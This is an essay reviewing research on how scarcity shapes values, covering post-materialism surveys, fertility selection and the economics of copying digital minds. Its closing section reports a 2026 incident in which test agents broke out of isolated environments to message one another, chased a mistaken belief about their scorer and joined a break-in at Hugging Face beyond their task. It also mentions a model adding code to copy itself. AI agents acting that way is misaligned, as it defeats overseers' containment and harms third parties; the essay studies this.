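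This is close to a test of what happens when a poor district becomes rich. If constraint had been the whole explanation, the old would have changed their priorities along with the young once Europe prospered. Selection is much too slow to explain the change. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists twelve to one, and for the two groups to become equal within two generations, post-materialists would have needed about three and a half times as many surviving children as materialists, even if every child copied its parents' values perfectly.

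The younger cohorts were more secure, but they also had more schooling and had not fought in a war, so any of these differences could explain their values. Two findings favour security. In poor countries that had seen little economic growth in the previous fifty years, young and old held similar values. And in Western Europe, people born between 1966 and 1985 were no more post-materialist than those born just before them, even though schooling had kept expanding. Inglehart attributes this to youth unemployment, welfare cuts and rising inequality, which left most people's real incomes little changed. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result.

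### What the survival scale measures

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, asks about many more subjects. Inglehart and a colleague averaged each country's answers and used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. One dimension runs from "survival" values to "self-expression" values. Some of the answers most typical of the survival end are these, with their correlations with the scale:

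| Answer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Has materialist priorities | 0.87 |
| Men make better political leaders than women | 0.86 |
| Is not highly satisfied with life | 0.84 |
| A woman has to have children to be fulfilled | 0.83 |
| Rejects foreigners, homosexuals and people with AIDS as neighbours | 0.81 |
| A good income and safe job matter more than accomplishment and pleasant colleagues | 0.74 |
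| Does not rate own health as very good | 0.73 |
| You have to be very careful about trusting people | 0.56 |

Several items on the "survival values" scale, such as health and satisfaction, are not values. People in poor countries have worse health and less reason to be satisfied, so part of the link between poverty and "survival values" comes from how the scale is built. Looking at individual questions about values avoids this problem. In five West European countries, the share of people who thought homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. The share who thought men had more right to a job than women when jobs were scarce fell from 34% in 1990 to 20% in 2006.

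Another criticism is that the same questions may not measure the same thing everywhere. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) tested a later scale from the same research programme. The scale combines twelve questions about personal autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality and political voice. He divided the world into ten cultural zones, and in each zone at least one question was nearly unrelated to the value it should have measured, or related to it in the wrong direction. Only the questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce formed a scale that he could validly compare across countries.

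Inglehart and his co-author Christian Welzel answered that their scales describe societies rather than personalities, so it matters little whether each person's answers are consistent with one another. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, add that some of the apparent failures have an arithmetic cause. When almost everybody gives the highest answer to a question, the answers hardly vary, so they cannot correlate strongly with anything. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong.

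The dispute matters most for comparisons between distant countries. Inglehart reports that materialists outnumber post-materialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan, while post-materialists lead by 5 to 1 in Sweden, but these ratios are only a rough guide to the size of the gap. The dispute does less to weaken the European cohort comparisons, because they follow the same countries over time. Sokolov quotes earlier critics who thought such scales were comparable across a few rich Western societies but not elsewhere.

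Another challenge is that values may have changed before economies grew. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* contrasts the theory that prosperity leads people to value individualism and diversity with the theory that economies could not develop until such values had spread. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, used the birth cohorts in recent surveys to reconstruct a century of values in different nations, then compared them with national income decade by decade. Declines in religion's everyday importance generally came before economic growth, and tolerance for individual rights predicted growth even better. In his thesis, *Measuring the Dynamics of Cultural Values and their Role in Human Development* (2019), Ruck concludes that development is unlikely to cause changes in values.

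That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The method treats what old people say now as a record of what their generation believed when young, which assumes a strong version of the socialisation hypothesis. Inglehart's theory is also about whether children can take survival for granted, which depends on welfare and peace as well as income, so a country might become safer for children before its economy grew quickly. Still, Ruck's results make it harder to treat rising income as the usual starting point.

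### Foragers, farmers and fuel

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), applies a similar idea to the whole of human history. He argues that each way of capturing energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and that each kind of society rewards certain values. Foragers, he writes, "value equality over most kinds of hierarchy and are quite tolerant of violence" (quoted in Pitetti's 2017 review of the book). In his account, farmers accepted hierarchy and were less tolerant of violence, and people who live on fossil fuels dislike both. According to Ranalli's *Fueling Value Change* (2016), tolerance of violence falls steadily as energy per person rises, while tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then falls again.

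Foragers and farmers both lived near subsistence for most of their history, yet on Morris's account they held nearly opposite views about rank. This is evidence against the idea that subsistence has one characteristic set of values. How people got their food seems to have mattered more than how little they had to spare.

Hanson gives wealth a larger role. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, he suggests that farming required people to do things that felt unnatural, and that religion, honour and fear of punishment kept them at it. Those pressures worked best on the poor, so as industry made people richer, they drifted back towards forager attitudes, such as sexual freedom and dislike of cruelty. He thinks the contrast between foragers and farmers fits fairly well with the difference between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey.

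He tried a rough test in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026). He asked three AI language models to list a hundred cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify each change as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. These are the average shares of the classifiable changes that went towards forager ways:

| Period | Towards forager ways |
|---|---|
| 1400–1726 | 37% |
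| 1726–1826 | 59% |
| 1826–1926 | 65% |
| 1926–2026 | 89% |

The earliest figure fits better than it might seem to, because English labourers were much poorer in 1650 than in 1400. But the models both selected and classified the changes, and their training data on history came from writers who may already see the last century as steady progress towards equality. The figures also barely rise between the second period and the third, when Western incomes grew far more. Hanson adds education and better communications as causes of the recent trend, which makes his account more believable but gives wealth a smaller role.

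Hanson and Morris both matched values to broad stages of history that they already knew. Morris writes that "each age gets the thought it needs", to which The Humanist's review of his book responds "Tautology alert!" If farmers had despised kings, someone could have argued that farming needed independent-minded smallholders. It is easy to find a story that fits only three stages. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) argues more broadly that evolutionary accounts of moral beliefs are at best speculative explanations of how those beliefs could have arisen. Inglehart is in a stronger position because he published his prediction in 1971 and then waited to see whether it held. For a comparable test, Morris would need to predict the values of societies he did not use to build his theory, such as herding peoples or oil monarchies.

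Some critics also think these theories leave out power. According to Pitetti, Richard Seaford objected in his response to Morris in the same book that Morris simply assumes competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. *Theory and Method* (2002) objects that Inglehart's theory derives values from economic conditions alone, and argues that social groups develop ideologies that serve their own interests. Perhaps peasants respected rank because farming worked better that way, or perhaps because landlords and priests had the means to teach them to. If they were taught to, equally poor peasants without landlords might have held quite different values.

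### Strict norms and exploration

The evidence mostly suggests that people who have lived with scarcity are less tolerant of unusual behaviour, the opposite of what might be expected if scarcity made preferences more flexible. For *Differences between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Michele Gelfand and colleagues asked 6,823 people in 33 nations whether their countries had many norms that people were supposed to follow, and whether others would strongly disapprove of anyone who broke them. Nations that had faced more food shortages, natural disasters, disease and threats from neighbours tended to have stricter norms. The correlation between strictness and food deprivation was about 0.5, so food deprivation accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between nations.

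Gelfand's explanation is that people who face a common danger need to coordinate, and strict norms help them do so. A village that shares one irrigation channel in a drought cannot let each family open the gate when it likes. But 33 nations are a small sample, and neighbouring nations share much of their history. War and disease can also threaten rich countries, and Singapore and Norway, both rich, scored as fairly strict. The study therefore supports a link between danger and conformity better than one between low income and conformity.

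In *Psychological Origins of the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Nicolas Baumard suggests that rising living standards in England made more people inventive, because people with plenty are freer to wait, trust strangers and try things that may not work. He draws on life-history theory, which biologists use to explain why some organisms grow slowly and invest in the future while others reproduce early. Critics doubt that a theory developed largely to compare species can explain differences between people raised in comfort and people raised in scarcity. The data give little support to one part of the idea, that people discount the future because they expect to die young. *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity* (Mitra, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) cites an analysis of 53 countries in which mortality risk accounted for only 0.13% of the observed discounting.

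Baumard also has trouble explaining the history. English labourers earned high wages around 1400, but no industrial revolution followed, and the Dutch were richer than the English for much of the seventeenth century. Baumard could answer that the comfort of the middle classes mattered more than that of labourers, since most inventors came from the middle classes. Even so, Ruck found that tolerance came before growth, which suggests that affluence did not set off the change, at least in the twentieth century.

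### Attention and time horizons

Experiments can separate the effects of scarcity from those of other differences between rich and poor people. In one well-known series, researchers had people play simple games and gave some players far fewer resources than others. Those with fewer resources focused on the immediate task, borrowed too much against later rounds and saved too little. Other studies found that scarcity leads people to think more about trade-offs, such as what else they could buy with the same money.

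These results have a mixed replication record. In *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that brief experimental reminders of scarcity sometimes have smaller effects than researchers once assumed, and smaller effects than long-term poverty. They cite, among other replications, a 2021 audit by O'Donnell and colleagues, who repeated twenty studies of scarcity and found some clear successes and some clear failures. Feeling short of money for an hour in a laboratory may in any case be very unlike growing up poor.

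Mitra and colleagues think unpredictable expenses matter more than low income itself. In their simulation, an agent starts a plan with a stock of resources and collects a reward at the end if the stock lasts. At each step, either a shock uses up some of the stock or the eventual reward grows. When shocks came 5% of the time, the longest plan available, 1,000 steps, was best for agents with both large and small stocks. At 30%, the best plan lasted about 570 steps for agents with large stocks and about 270 for those with small ones.

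They then asked people to run a simulated farm on a small budget, choosing between crops that differed in risk and in how soon they paid. In turbulent periods, when costs exceeded the budget about a third of the time, players moved towards crops that paid sooner. Without shocks, they chose longer-term crops, even though they were still poor. Predictable shocks shortened players' horizons less than unpredictable ones.

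This matters for the argument about subsistence because a subsistence income can be steady or erratic. A village with small but reliable harvests might plan decades ahead, while a richer one on a flood plain might plan only a year ahead. Players in the experiment changed their choices within a single game, which shows that they were adjusting their plans, not acquiring a lasting preference for the present. Longer hardship may have a more lasting effect. Mitra and colleagues cite evidence that living through the Great Depression affected people's later willingness to invest in shares.

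Law and colleagues asked whether poverty also reduces concern for people who will live long after us. They found the following in three studies:

- Across 144 countries, poorer and more unequal nations scored lower on measures of concern for future generations and of farsighted policy.
- Among 123,502 people in 34 European countries, those who placed themselves higher on the social scale felt more obliged to make sacrifices for future lives. The link was stronger in more equal countries.
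- Among 1,264 Americans in an experiment, those whom the researchers randomly gave more resources passed more on to future generations, but not more in proportion to what they had.

The experiment gives the clearest evidence about cause, and the effect it found looks like constraint. Participants given more money could afford to donate more, but they did not donate a larger share of it. Participants who were better off in real life also donated more, regardless of how much the experiment gave them. That could reflect something learned over years of security, or it could be constraint again, since a person with savings can more easily part with money won in a study. In the surveys, cause could also run the other way, since people who care about the future may do better in life because they plan.

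### Why the poorest refuse good bets

Aid workers have long wondered why very poor farmers turn down new seeds, tools and loans that would raise their average income. Stanford University's *Evolutionary theory of economic decisions* describes an answer from James Holland Jones of Stanford and Michael Price of the Santa Fe Institute. A single generation with no children ends a lineage, so natural selection should favour people who avoid even rare disasters. A herding household may keep hardy camels as well as its more productive goats, because the camels will survive a drought.

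Jones argues that the poor have everything to lose and are closer to losing it, contrary to some people's view of them as natural entrepreneurs with nothing to lose. Suppose a new seed doubles the harvest in nine years out of ten and fails completely in the tenth. A family with no reserves that plants only this seed has a 35% chance of getting through ten years without starving. A family that keeps a year's food in reserve, and can replace it after one good harvest, starves only if two failures come in a row, so its chance is about 92%. The first family can therefore be right to refuse the seed and the second right to plant it, even if both want the same things.

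Jones and Price had planned experiments to test the theory but had not yet run them. The theory also does not cover the poor man who gambles to reach the income he needs to marry. But it explains how people who readily change crops in response to the weather could still refuse one that nobody in the village has tried.

### Three kinds of flexibility

The poor are probably more willing to accept substitutes, at least among goods. A family that can barely afford food has to know what it would give up for a sack of rice, and will eat millet if rice is too expensive. Its members may still care just as much which grain they eat, and many would go back to rice as soon as they could. This willingness to substitute doesn't extend to conduct. The same family may refuse to let a daughter marry an outsider, and in places with strict norms it may suffer if it allows the marriage.

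Plans and priorities shift with conditions. Europeans became more materialist when inflation rose and less so when it fell, and players in the farming game lengthened or shortened their plans as costs changed. But early experience seems to limit how much people change. Europeans who grew up before the war kept most of their old priorities through decades of prosperity. If hardship had taught them to adapt their wants to their conditions, they should have been the first to adjust to prosperity.

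None of these studies measured whether people hold abstract aims, such as a general wish for descendants. People in poorer countries are more likely to say that a woman needs children to be fulfilled, but that is a belief about how women should live, and someone could hold it while wanting only two grandchildren. They also put more weight on income, which can serve almost any purpose. But people who feel secure choose free speech and "a society where ideas count", which are more abstract goals than stable prices. So the evidence on people raised in scarcity gives little support to the idea that poverty makes people's aims more general.

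People can also unlearn what they learn from scarcity. Inglehart expects lasting economic decline to bring materialist values back, just as prosperity weakened them, and the stalled shift among younger West Europeans is consistent with that. Some wants may change more slowly, though. Pirinsky (2026), in *Evolving Preferences*, suggests that people find scarce things especially rewarding, and that the reward can stay too high after those things become plentiful, so societies develop norms of moderation to limit overconsumption.

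The speed of the change in Europe is evidence that selection during centuries near subsistence did not remove people's capacity to care about self-expression. If it had, children born after 1945 could not have come to care about it so easily after one secure upbringing. Selection may have altered other traits that no survey measured. But the priorities Inglehart studied seem able to change within a generation despite a long history of poverty, and they could presumably change back as quickly if later generations became poor.

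## Whether subsistence would return for people or digital minds

Whether later generations become poor depends partly on their size, and most countries are now heading for smaller populations. Spears and Geruso argue in *With a Whimper* (2023) that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and further than people commonly understand. If women in a country averaged 1.5 children, rather than the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the parents, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. After ten generations, the country would have less than 4% of its original population.

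Robin Hanson does not expect this to last. In *Future Fertility* he says the fall in births that follows wealth is not adaptive, and he warns against judging our descendants' fertility by how we feel now. He has seen several women suddenly find, a decade or so later, that they very much wanted children. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he predicts that one or more insular, fertile cultures like the Amish will take over the world by outbreeding everyone else.

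### Do children inherit large families?

Selection can raise fertility only if people from large families tend to have large families themselves. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that they do. In countries where birth rates have already fallen, estimates of the heritability of fertility are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for 20% to 40% of the variation in how many children people have.

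Selection should have removed such differences long ago, and it apparently had done so before birth rates fell, since the heritability among Danish twins was then close to zero. Collins and Page suggest that contraception and new attitudes gave old genetic differences a new effect on fertility. A woman with little interest in babies might once have had six anyway but may now have none.

Their model starts from the fact that the average child lives in a larger family than the average couple has. If one couple has one child and another has three, the average couple has two, but three of the four children have a family of three, so the average child's family has 2.5. Let *f* be average fertility, *θ* the size of the average child's family and *h*² the heritability. Fertility then changes each generation by

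*h*²(*θ* − *f*).

Collins and Page assume a spread of family sizes that makes *θ* always one child more than *f*. They set *h*² at 0.3, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation in every country that has finished its transition to small families. They project a world average of 2.21 children per woman by the end of the century, compared with 1.82 under the standard United Nations method, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

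Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that this model makes fertility rise continually once the transition is over, whereas in developed countries it has fallen over the past half century. Collins and Page say that cultural change could speed up or delay the rise, but the model makes people's family size depend only on earlier family sizes, so it cannot represent a new norm, a new contraceptive or a rise in house prices.

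Arenberg and colleagues show that a fertile group can shrink even though its children tend to take after their parents. Suppose each woman in the group has *F* daughters, and a share *p* of them keep their mothers' preference for large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

*p* × *F* < 1.

In their main example, some people do join the fertile group. Fertile women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters keep the preference. Other women have only 0.33 daughters each, and 25% of those daughters switch to the fertile way of life. The fertile group eventually makes up about three-quarters of the population, but the population still shrinks by a little over 1% per generation.

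They also doubt that *F* will stay high. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, women born more recently had fewer children by age 30. The same was true in all sixteen groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. Religious Americans still have more children than others, but in both groups women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s.

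How strongly children inherit their parents' family size also changes over time. Using data from 40 developing countries, Vogl found in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* that the link between parents' and children's family sizes broke down when fertility began to fall, then strengthened again later. If it keeps strengthening, past declines in fertility are a poor guide to what selection will do next. For families to grow, selection would still have to outpace whatever keeps making them smaller.

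### Groups that kept growing and groups that slowed

Hanson argued in 2009 that fertile groups would grow faster than the economy, and named the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons as examples. At least two of the three now grow much more slowly than they used to. The forum post *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports that the Mormon church gained 121,000 new children in 2010 but only 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic.

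The Hutterites, who farm in colonies and own property in common, once had more than ten births per woman. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that this had fallen to 4.8 by 1990, as people married later and more left. Steven Nolt, who directed the census, suggests housing may play a part, because colonies build to a fairly standard plan and a couple cannot simply add a room.

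The number of Hutterite colonies grew by 12.6% between 2009 and 2024. At that rate it would double in about 87 years. That is slow for Hutterites but fast enough for Hanson's argument, which requires only that a substantial part of the population double at least once a century for long enough.

The Amish are stronger evidence for him. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. According to Penn State, Amish women have an average of 6.1 children, and about 85% of people born Amish stay. That makes about three daughters per woman, of whom 2.6 stay, so *p* × *F* is far above one. With the same retention, Amish fertility could fall to about 2.4 children before the group stopped growing. Few of the new members are converts. Records covering seventy or eighty years list only 154 outsiders who joined.

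If the Amish kept doubling every 20 to 22 years, they would number eight billion in about three centuries. One reason to doubt that they can is that a few hundred thousand people can live differently from eight billion. Another is that growth itself may push people into ways of life that go with smaller families, because farmland becomes harder to afford as the population grows. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, note that farming families and members of strict churches have more children than other Amish, but most Amish households no longer farm. So far the effect on family size is small. Wasao, Anderson and Mpody (2021), in *The persistently high fertility of a North American population*, compared Amish families in Ohio in 1988 and 2015 and still found high fertility.

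Selection may also act through who leaves. One reader of the retrospective cites an estimate that 18–24% of young Amish used to leave, compared with 10–15% more recently. Those who leave take with them any traits that made them restless, so those traits may become rarer in the next generation. But fewer may leave now simply because the outside world has become less attractive. Another reader replied that such selection could favour conformity rather than a wish for children. Conformists would have smaller families if their neighbours did, so the spread of conformity would not necessarily keep families large.

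Hanson accepts that only a few groups in recent centuries have been insular enough to resist the surrounding culture. Over a long enough future, though, his argument requires only one group to become that insular and stay that way. The record so far shows that a group can do this for about a century, which is short compared with the period his argument requires.

### Outnumbered but not poor

Bryan Caplan agrees that biological people will probably return to something like subsistence eventually, but in *Good News About Subsistence* he objects to gloom about that prospect. A couple who dislike their family's income per head can raise it by having fewer children. If they fear that their neighbours' large families will reduce their children's wages, they can put the money they save into a trust that owns land and capital, which become more valuable as the population grows.

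Hanson would answer that such families become a tiny fraction of the population. Caplan concedes this, but a dynasty that always replaces itself can keep a steady number of members and last as long as everyone else does, even as the rest of the population grows.

The reply depends on the dynasty having enough children to replace itself. Many people whose values Caplan wants to reassure us about now have fewer than two children, and for them the trust only makes the last heir very rich. The reply also depends on the heirs keeping their property. A thousand families who own a valley can be secure when ten thousand other families live nearby, but they are much less secure when there are ten million landless families who can vote or fight.

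Caplan also argues that "subsistence" need not mean drudgery. The average person would be able to afford only two children, but art, science and entertainment might be extremely cheap by then, so anyone willing to have one fewer child could buy a huge amount of all three. He concludes that our descendants will work hard for their children mainly because they care about children more than we do, rather than because they are forced to.

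This does not refute Hanson's prediction about values. People who choose the entertainment over the child leave fewer successors, so selection still acts against that preference. Caplan adds that the dissenters in each generation could live well, and that those who stop at two children could keep living well indefinitely.

### Copies made for profit

Human populations grow slowly even in the fastest-growing groups, because a worker takes about twenty years to raise and parents seldom do it for the money. Digital minds would remove both limits. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson says that falling fertility will soon shrink the human population and eventually stop innovation, leaving time for only a little over half a century's worth of progress at earlier rates. But he thinks human-level AI or emulations might arrive before innovation stops and make up for the missing people.

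His book *The Age of Em* explores a world in which emulations (ems) come first. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that factories could produce ems rapidly. The ems would take people's jobs, and their numbers would grow until wages fell close to subsistence, so they would have to work most of the time. He estimates that the economy would double roughly every month instead of every fifteen years, because the supply of workers would no longer limit its growth.

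Suppose a digital accountant earns $20 an hour, and the computer and power it needs cost $2. Whoever makes another copy gains $18 for every hour it works, so people keep making copies, and competition among them lowers the wage until it is close to $2. Subsistence for a digital mind is the income at which nobody gains by adding a copy and nobody has to switch one off.

How far wages fall for a given number of copies depends on what else production needs. Let *L* be the amount of labour and *F* the amount of everything that nobody can quickly make more of, such as land, energy or factories. Suppose output is

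*Y* = *L*^0.6 × *F*^0.4.

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is

*w* = 0.6 × (*F*/*L*)^0.4.

With *F* fixed, the results are as follows:

| Workers | Wage | Total output | Income of the owners of *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 40% | 4× | 4× |
| 100× | 16% | 16× | 16× |
| 1,000× | 6% | 63× | 63× |

Copying stops when the wage falls to the cost of running a copy. If that cost is a tenth of today's wage, there will be about 316 times as many workers as now, and if it is a hundredth, 100,000 times as many. Cheaper computers would not make digital workers comfortable for long, because they would lower the wage at which another copy pays for itself. In Malthus's account, a better plough likewise raised labourers' living standards only temporarily.

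Better technology can hold wages up for a time. Productivity would have to rise almost sixteenfold to offset a thousandfold increase in workers. If the number of workers doubled every month while *F* stayed fixed, productivity would have to rise by about 32% a month to keep wages from falling. Hanson therefore expects wages to fall quickly if regulation allows it.

### Wages that cannot feed a person

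Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies similar reasoning to people who compete with machines. He wrote the analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. He uses "AGI" to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task, and "subsistence" to mean the minimum that keeps a person alive, which is a narrower idea than the income at which a population replaces itself.

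He thinks physical capital may be the bottleneck in the short run. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and many permits. If AI workers multiply faster than the railways, factories and tools they need, each extra worker adds little output, and wages fall.

But AI workers could also build railways, so Barnett considers labour and capital growing together. If production needs only these two, doubling both doubles output, and wages stay the same. If production also needs land, output doesn't fully double, and wages fall.

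The size of this second effect depends heavily on how much land matters. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in labour alone cuts the wage to 6% of its original level. A thousandfold increase in both labour and capital cuts it only to 50%, and a fall to 6% would take a trillionfold increase in both. For the same growth in labour, the wage therefore falls much more sharply in Barnett's short-run case than in his long-run case, but the short-run case holds only while capital lags behind.

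In his view, technology could keep wages rising for many years, perhaps faster than now, because more minds would produce more ideas. But like Hanson, he thinks physical limits must eventually slow progress. More workers would then mean lower wages, as they did before the Industrial Revolution.

When only humans worked, the deaths that Malthus described kept wages from staying below subsistence by reducing the number of workers. AI workers remove that limit. They do not need food, so their numbers can keep growing after human wages fall too low to buy it. Barnett imagines AI workers taking over land for computers until people who live by working can no longer afford food.

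He puts the chance that human wages fall below the survival level at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. He acknowledges that these are guesses. The model shows that wages could fall but doesn't predict when.

Barnett names several forces besides innovation and new capital that could keep wages up. Governments might protect human workers from competition, and customers might prefer a human waiter or nurse. People may also be slow to trust AI systems to govern and manage. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who goes further and thinks smart machines will always complement people. A doctor whose machines do the diagnosis would still work as a therapist, friend and motivational coach to wealthy patients. Such work could support many people if the rich are numerous and want human company, but this assumes that a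 digital friend will never be good enough.

Comparative advantage protects human wages less than some economists hope. It implies that people and machines can both gain if each does what it is relatively best at. Barnett accepts this but points out that it sets no minimum on what people earn, so someone may always be able to find work and still earn too little to live on.

### Poor workers and rich owners

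Barnett does not predict that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts the wage to 6% of its original level but multiplies the income of the owners of *F* by 63. Someone who earned nine-tenths of their income from work and a tenth from land would end up with more than six times as much, while someone with no land would lose almost all of their income. Caplan's trust would work the same way, protecting its owners from competition with machines as well as with other people's children.

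*Superintelligence 17* summarises a scenario from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, if substitutes for human labour are cheap, regulation is light and property rights are strong, capital earns nearly all income. Its owners become very wealthy, and everyone else depends on what the owners or the state give them.

Wages could therefore be at subsistence in a society where income per owner is extremely high. This matters for values because workers and owners face different kinds of selection. A digital worker with no savings cannot pay for an ideal out of its wage for long. An owner can pay for almost anything, but its share of wealth shrinks if other owners save more, as happened to the impatient traders in the market models.

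In an economy that doubles every month, that loss could be quick. Suppose every owner earns the same return, and one spends a tenth of that return on restoring old churches while the others reinvest all of theirs. After a year the restorer's wealth relative to theirs falls to 44% of its starting level, and after ten years to about 1/4,000. The restorer is still far richer than at the start and can restore more churches every month.

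When growth stops, however, the other owners have nothing new to invest in, so they can gain on the restorer only by buying the restorer's land. Heirs who spend all their rent on churches but never sell could keep the same share indefinitely. Selection would then act less on generosity than on whether each generation of heirs keeps the land.

### What could prevent it

Most ways to avoid subsistence either limit the number of minds or keep resources growing faster than that number. A singleton could limit the world's population. Without one, nations or smaller communities could set their own limits if they had the strong defensive advantage that Assadi describes, against migrants as well as invaders. They would also need to keep to those limits for generations while their neighbours' populations grew.

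A limit on copying digital minds would be harder to enforce than a limit on births. One illegal copy that doubled every month would become about a billion copies in two and a half years. But the copies would need computers to run on, so a government that controlled the supply of chips and electricity might not need to find every copy. It would, however, need the cooperation of any other country that could make chips.

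Human control over digital minds would not by itself prevent a return to subsistence. Hanson thinks people may impose strong controls for a while, out of hostility and fear, and that these could amount to slavery. But an owner who keeps everything a digital worker earns still has a reason to make another copy as long as its work is worth more than its power bill. The rules would have to control the number of copies or what they cost.

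A minimum wage for digital minds would do this indirectly. With the formula above, a minimum set at 40% of the original wage would stop the growth of labour at ten times its original level, because any further worker would add less than the minimum wage. Existing workers would earn more than they need to subsist. Countries without such a law would have cheaper labour, so a country with one would face pressure from outside, as does a country that subsidises a costly way of life.

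Property rules could protect newcomers in another way. *Superintelligence 17* reports Bostrom's argument that if every new mind can draw on a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources constrain it, because the lineages that copy themselves most take the most from the pool. This need not happen if creators must endow their offspring from their own funds. Suppose the law requires an endowment whose income is twice the cost of running a mind. A creator who can fund a hundred such endowments can make only a hundred minds, and each starts with an income above subsistence even if wages are close to it.

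The rule prevents destitution at birth, but it would also have to cover what those minds do next, because one that spent its capital and went bankrupt could still end up at subsistence. Selection through saving would also continue, since lineages that saved hard to endow more offspring would outgrow those that spent the money on something else. The rule also conflicts with widely held ideas about fairness, because a mind with no money would have no right to reproduce. One reader of the post noted that universal votes, a universal right to reproduce and a ban on buying elections will be hard to combine once people can pay to create new voters by copying minds.

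These rules might be needed even if growth had no limit, because every mind needs some energy to run. Hanson once wrote that he knew of no law limiting the value of an atom, though he later came to think growth must slow. Even if value per atom were unlimited, minds could multiply until they used all the available energy. Each would then have just enough energy to keep running but plenty of other goods, such as poetry, as in Caplan's comfortable version of subsistence.

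Spreading into space would put off a return to subsistence only for a time. If a civilisation expands in all directions at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, which is a yearly rate of 3/*t* after *t* years. That rate is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand, so a population that grows at a constant rate will eventually outgrow the space available.

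Competition between nations might also favour machines over people. A country that spent too much on raising children and too little on equipment would lose power to its rivals until it changed course or fell to them. This argument holds only if machines and minds remain distinct, because if the best machines are digital minds, building more equipment also adds to the population.

Subsistence might be less of a problem if the workers were not separate individuals. If millions of processes served one large mind and had no wishes of their own, their low running costs would no more be poverty than a liver cell's low energy use is. But large minds could also multiply until each had only just enough.

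Ideas could limit population growth without any law. A religion or political movement can grow by persuading its followers to spend their money on spreading its message instead of on having children. Genes or upbringing that make people resistant to such ideas would then spread, so growth would stay limited only if new ideas kept appearing that could persuade the resistant people too. It would be harder to limit the number of digital minds this way, because someone who wanted more workers could copy a version of a mind saved before it heard the message.

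Regular wars, epidemics or natural disasters could keep survivors prosperous, as plague did in medieval England. By Clark's definition, though, those survivors would still be at subsistence, but at a more comfortable level. Digital minds with backup copies in many places might lose few of their number to such disasters and so gain little prosperity from them.

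## Whether selection would act on the values of AI successors

Selection would change the values of digital minds only if they met Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal replication. Without variation, for example, digital workers who all wanted the same things could multiply a thousandfold and the population's values would stay the same. Digital minds could meet all three conditions, though in different ways from people.

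### How digital minds meet the conditions

Much of the variation among AI systems is deliberate. Ao and Wu (2026) point out in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that the main developers already restrict their models differently. For example, Anthropic gives its Claude models some "hard constraints" that customers cannot change, while xAI puts more emphasis on user control. Other differences arise when training teaches a model something its developers did not intend.

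AI systems might also come to design their own variations rather than wait for useful mutations to arise by chance. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider what would follow if AI systems began to evolve in Darwin's sense. According to the technology site Stuff, they suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to copy itself, then find and add code that supplies them.

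Inheritance among AI systems can be more exact than in biology, because a computer can copy a file and check the copy bit by bit. But developers also retrain their models, and agents learn as they work. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) therefore separates Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. It adds a third kind, in which agents themselves decide where to search for improvements.

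Agents can pick up aims from each other too. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were each working on a cybersecurity test in their own isolated computing environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

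In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Chassang (2026) uses the investigators' reports to trace how ideas spread. One agent shared notes that included a mistaken view of how the test's scorer worked. A later agent with the same task accepted this view and organised hundreds of others. Another noticed that the attack was outside its task but carried on, partly because its peers were doing it, and at least one refused. The reports do not suggest that any agent made full copies of itself, so the incident is evidence about how aims could spread between agents, but we can learn little from it about unequal replication.

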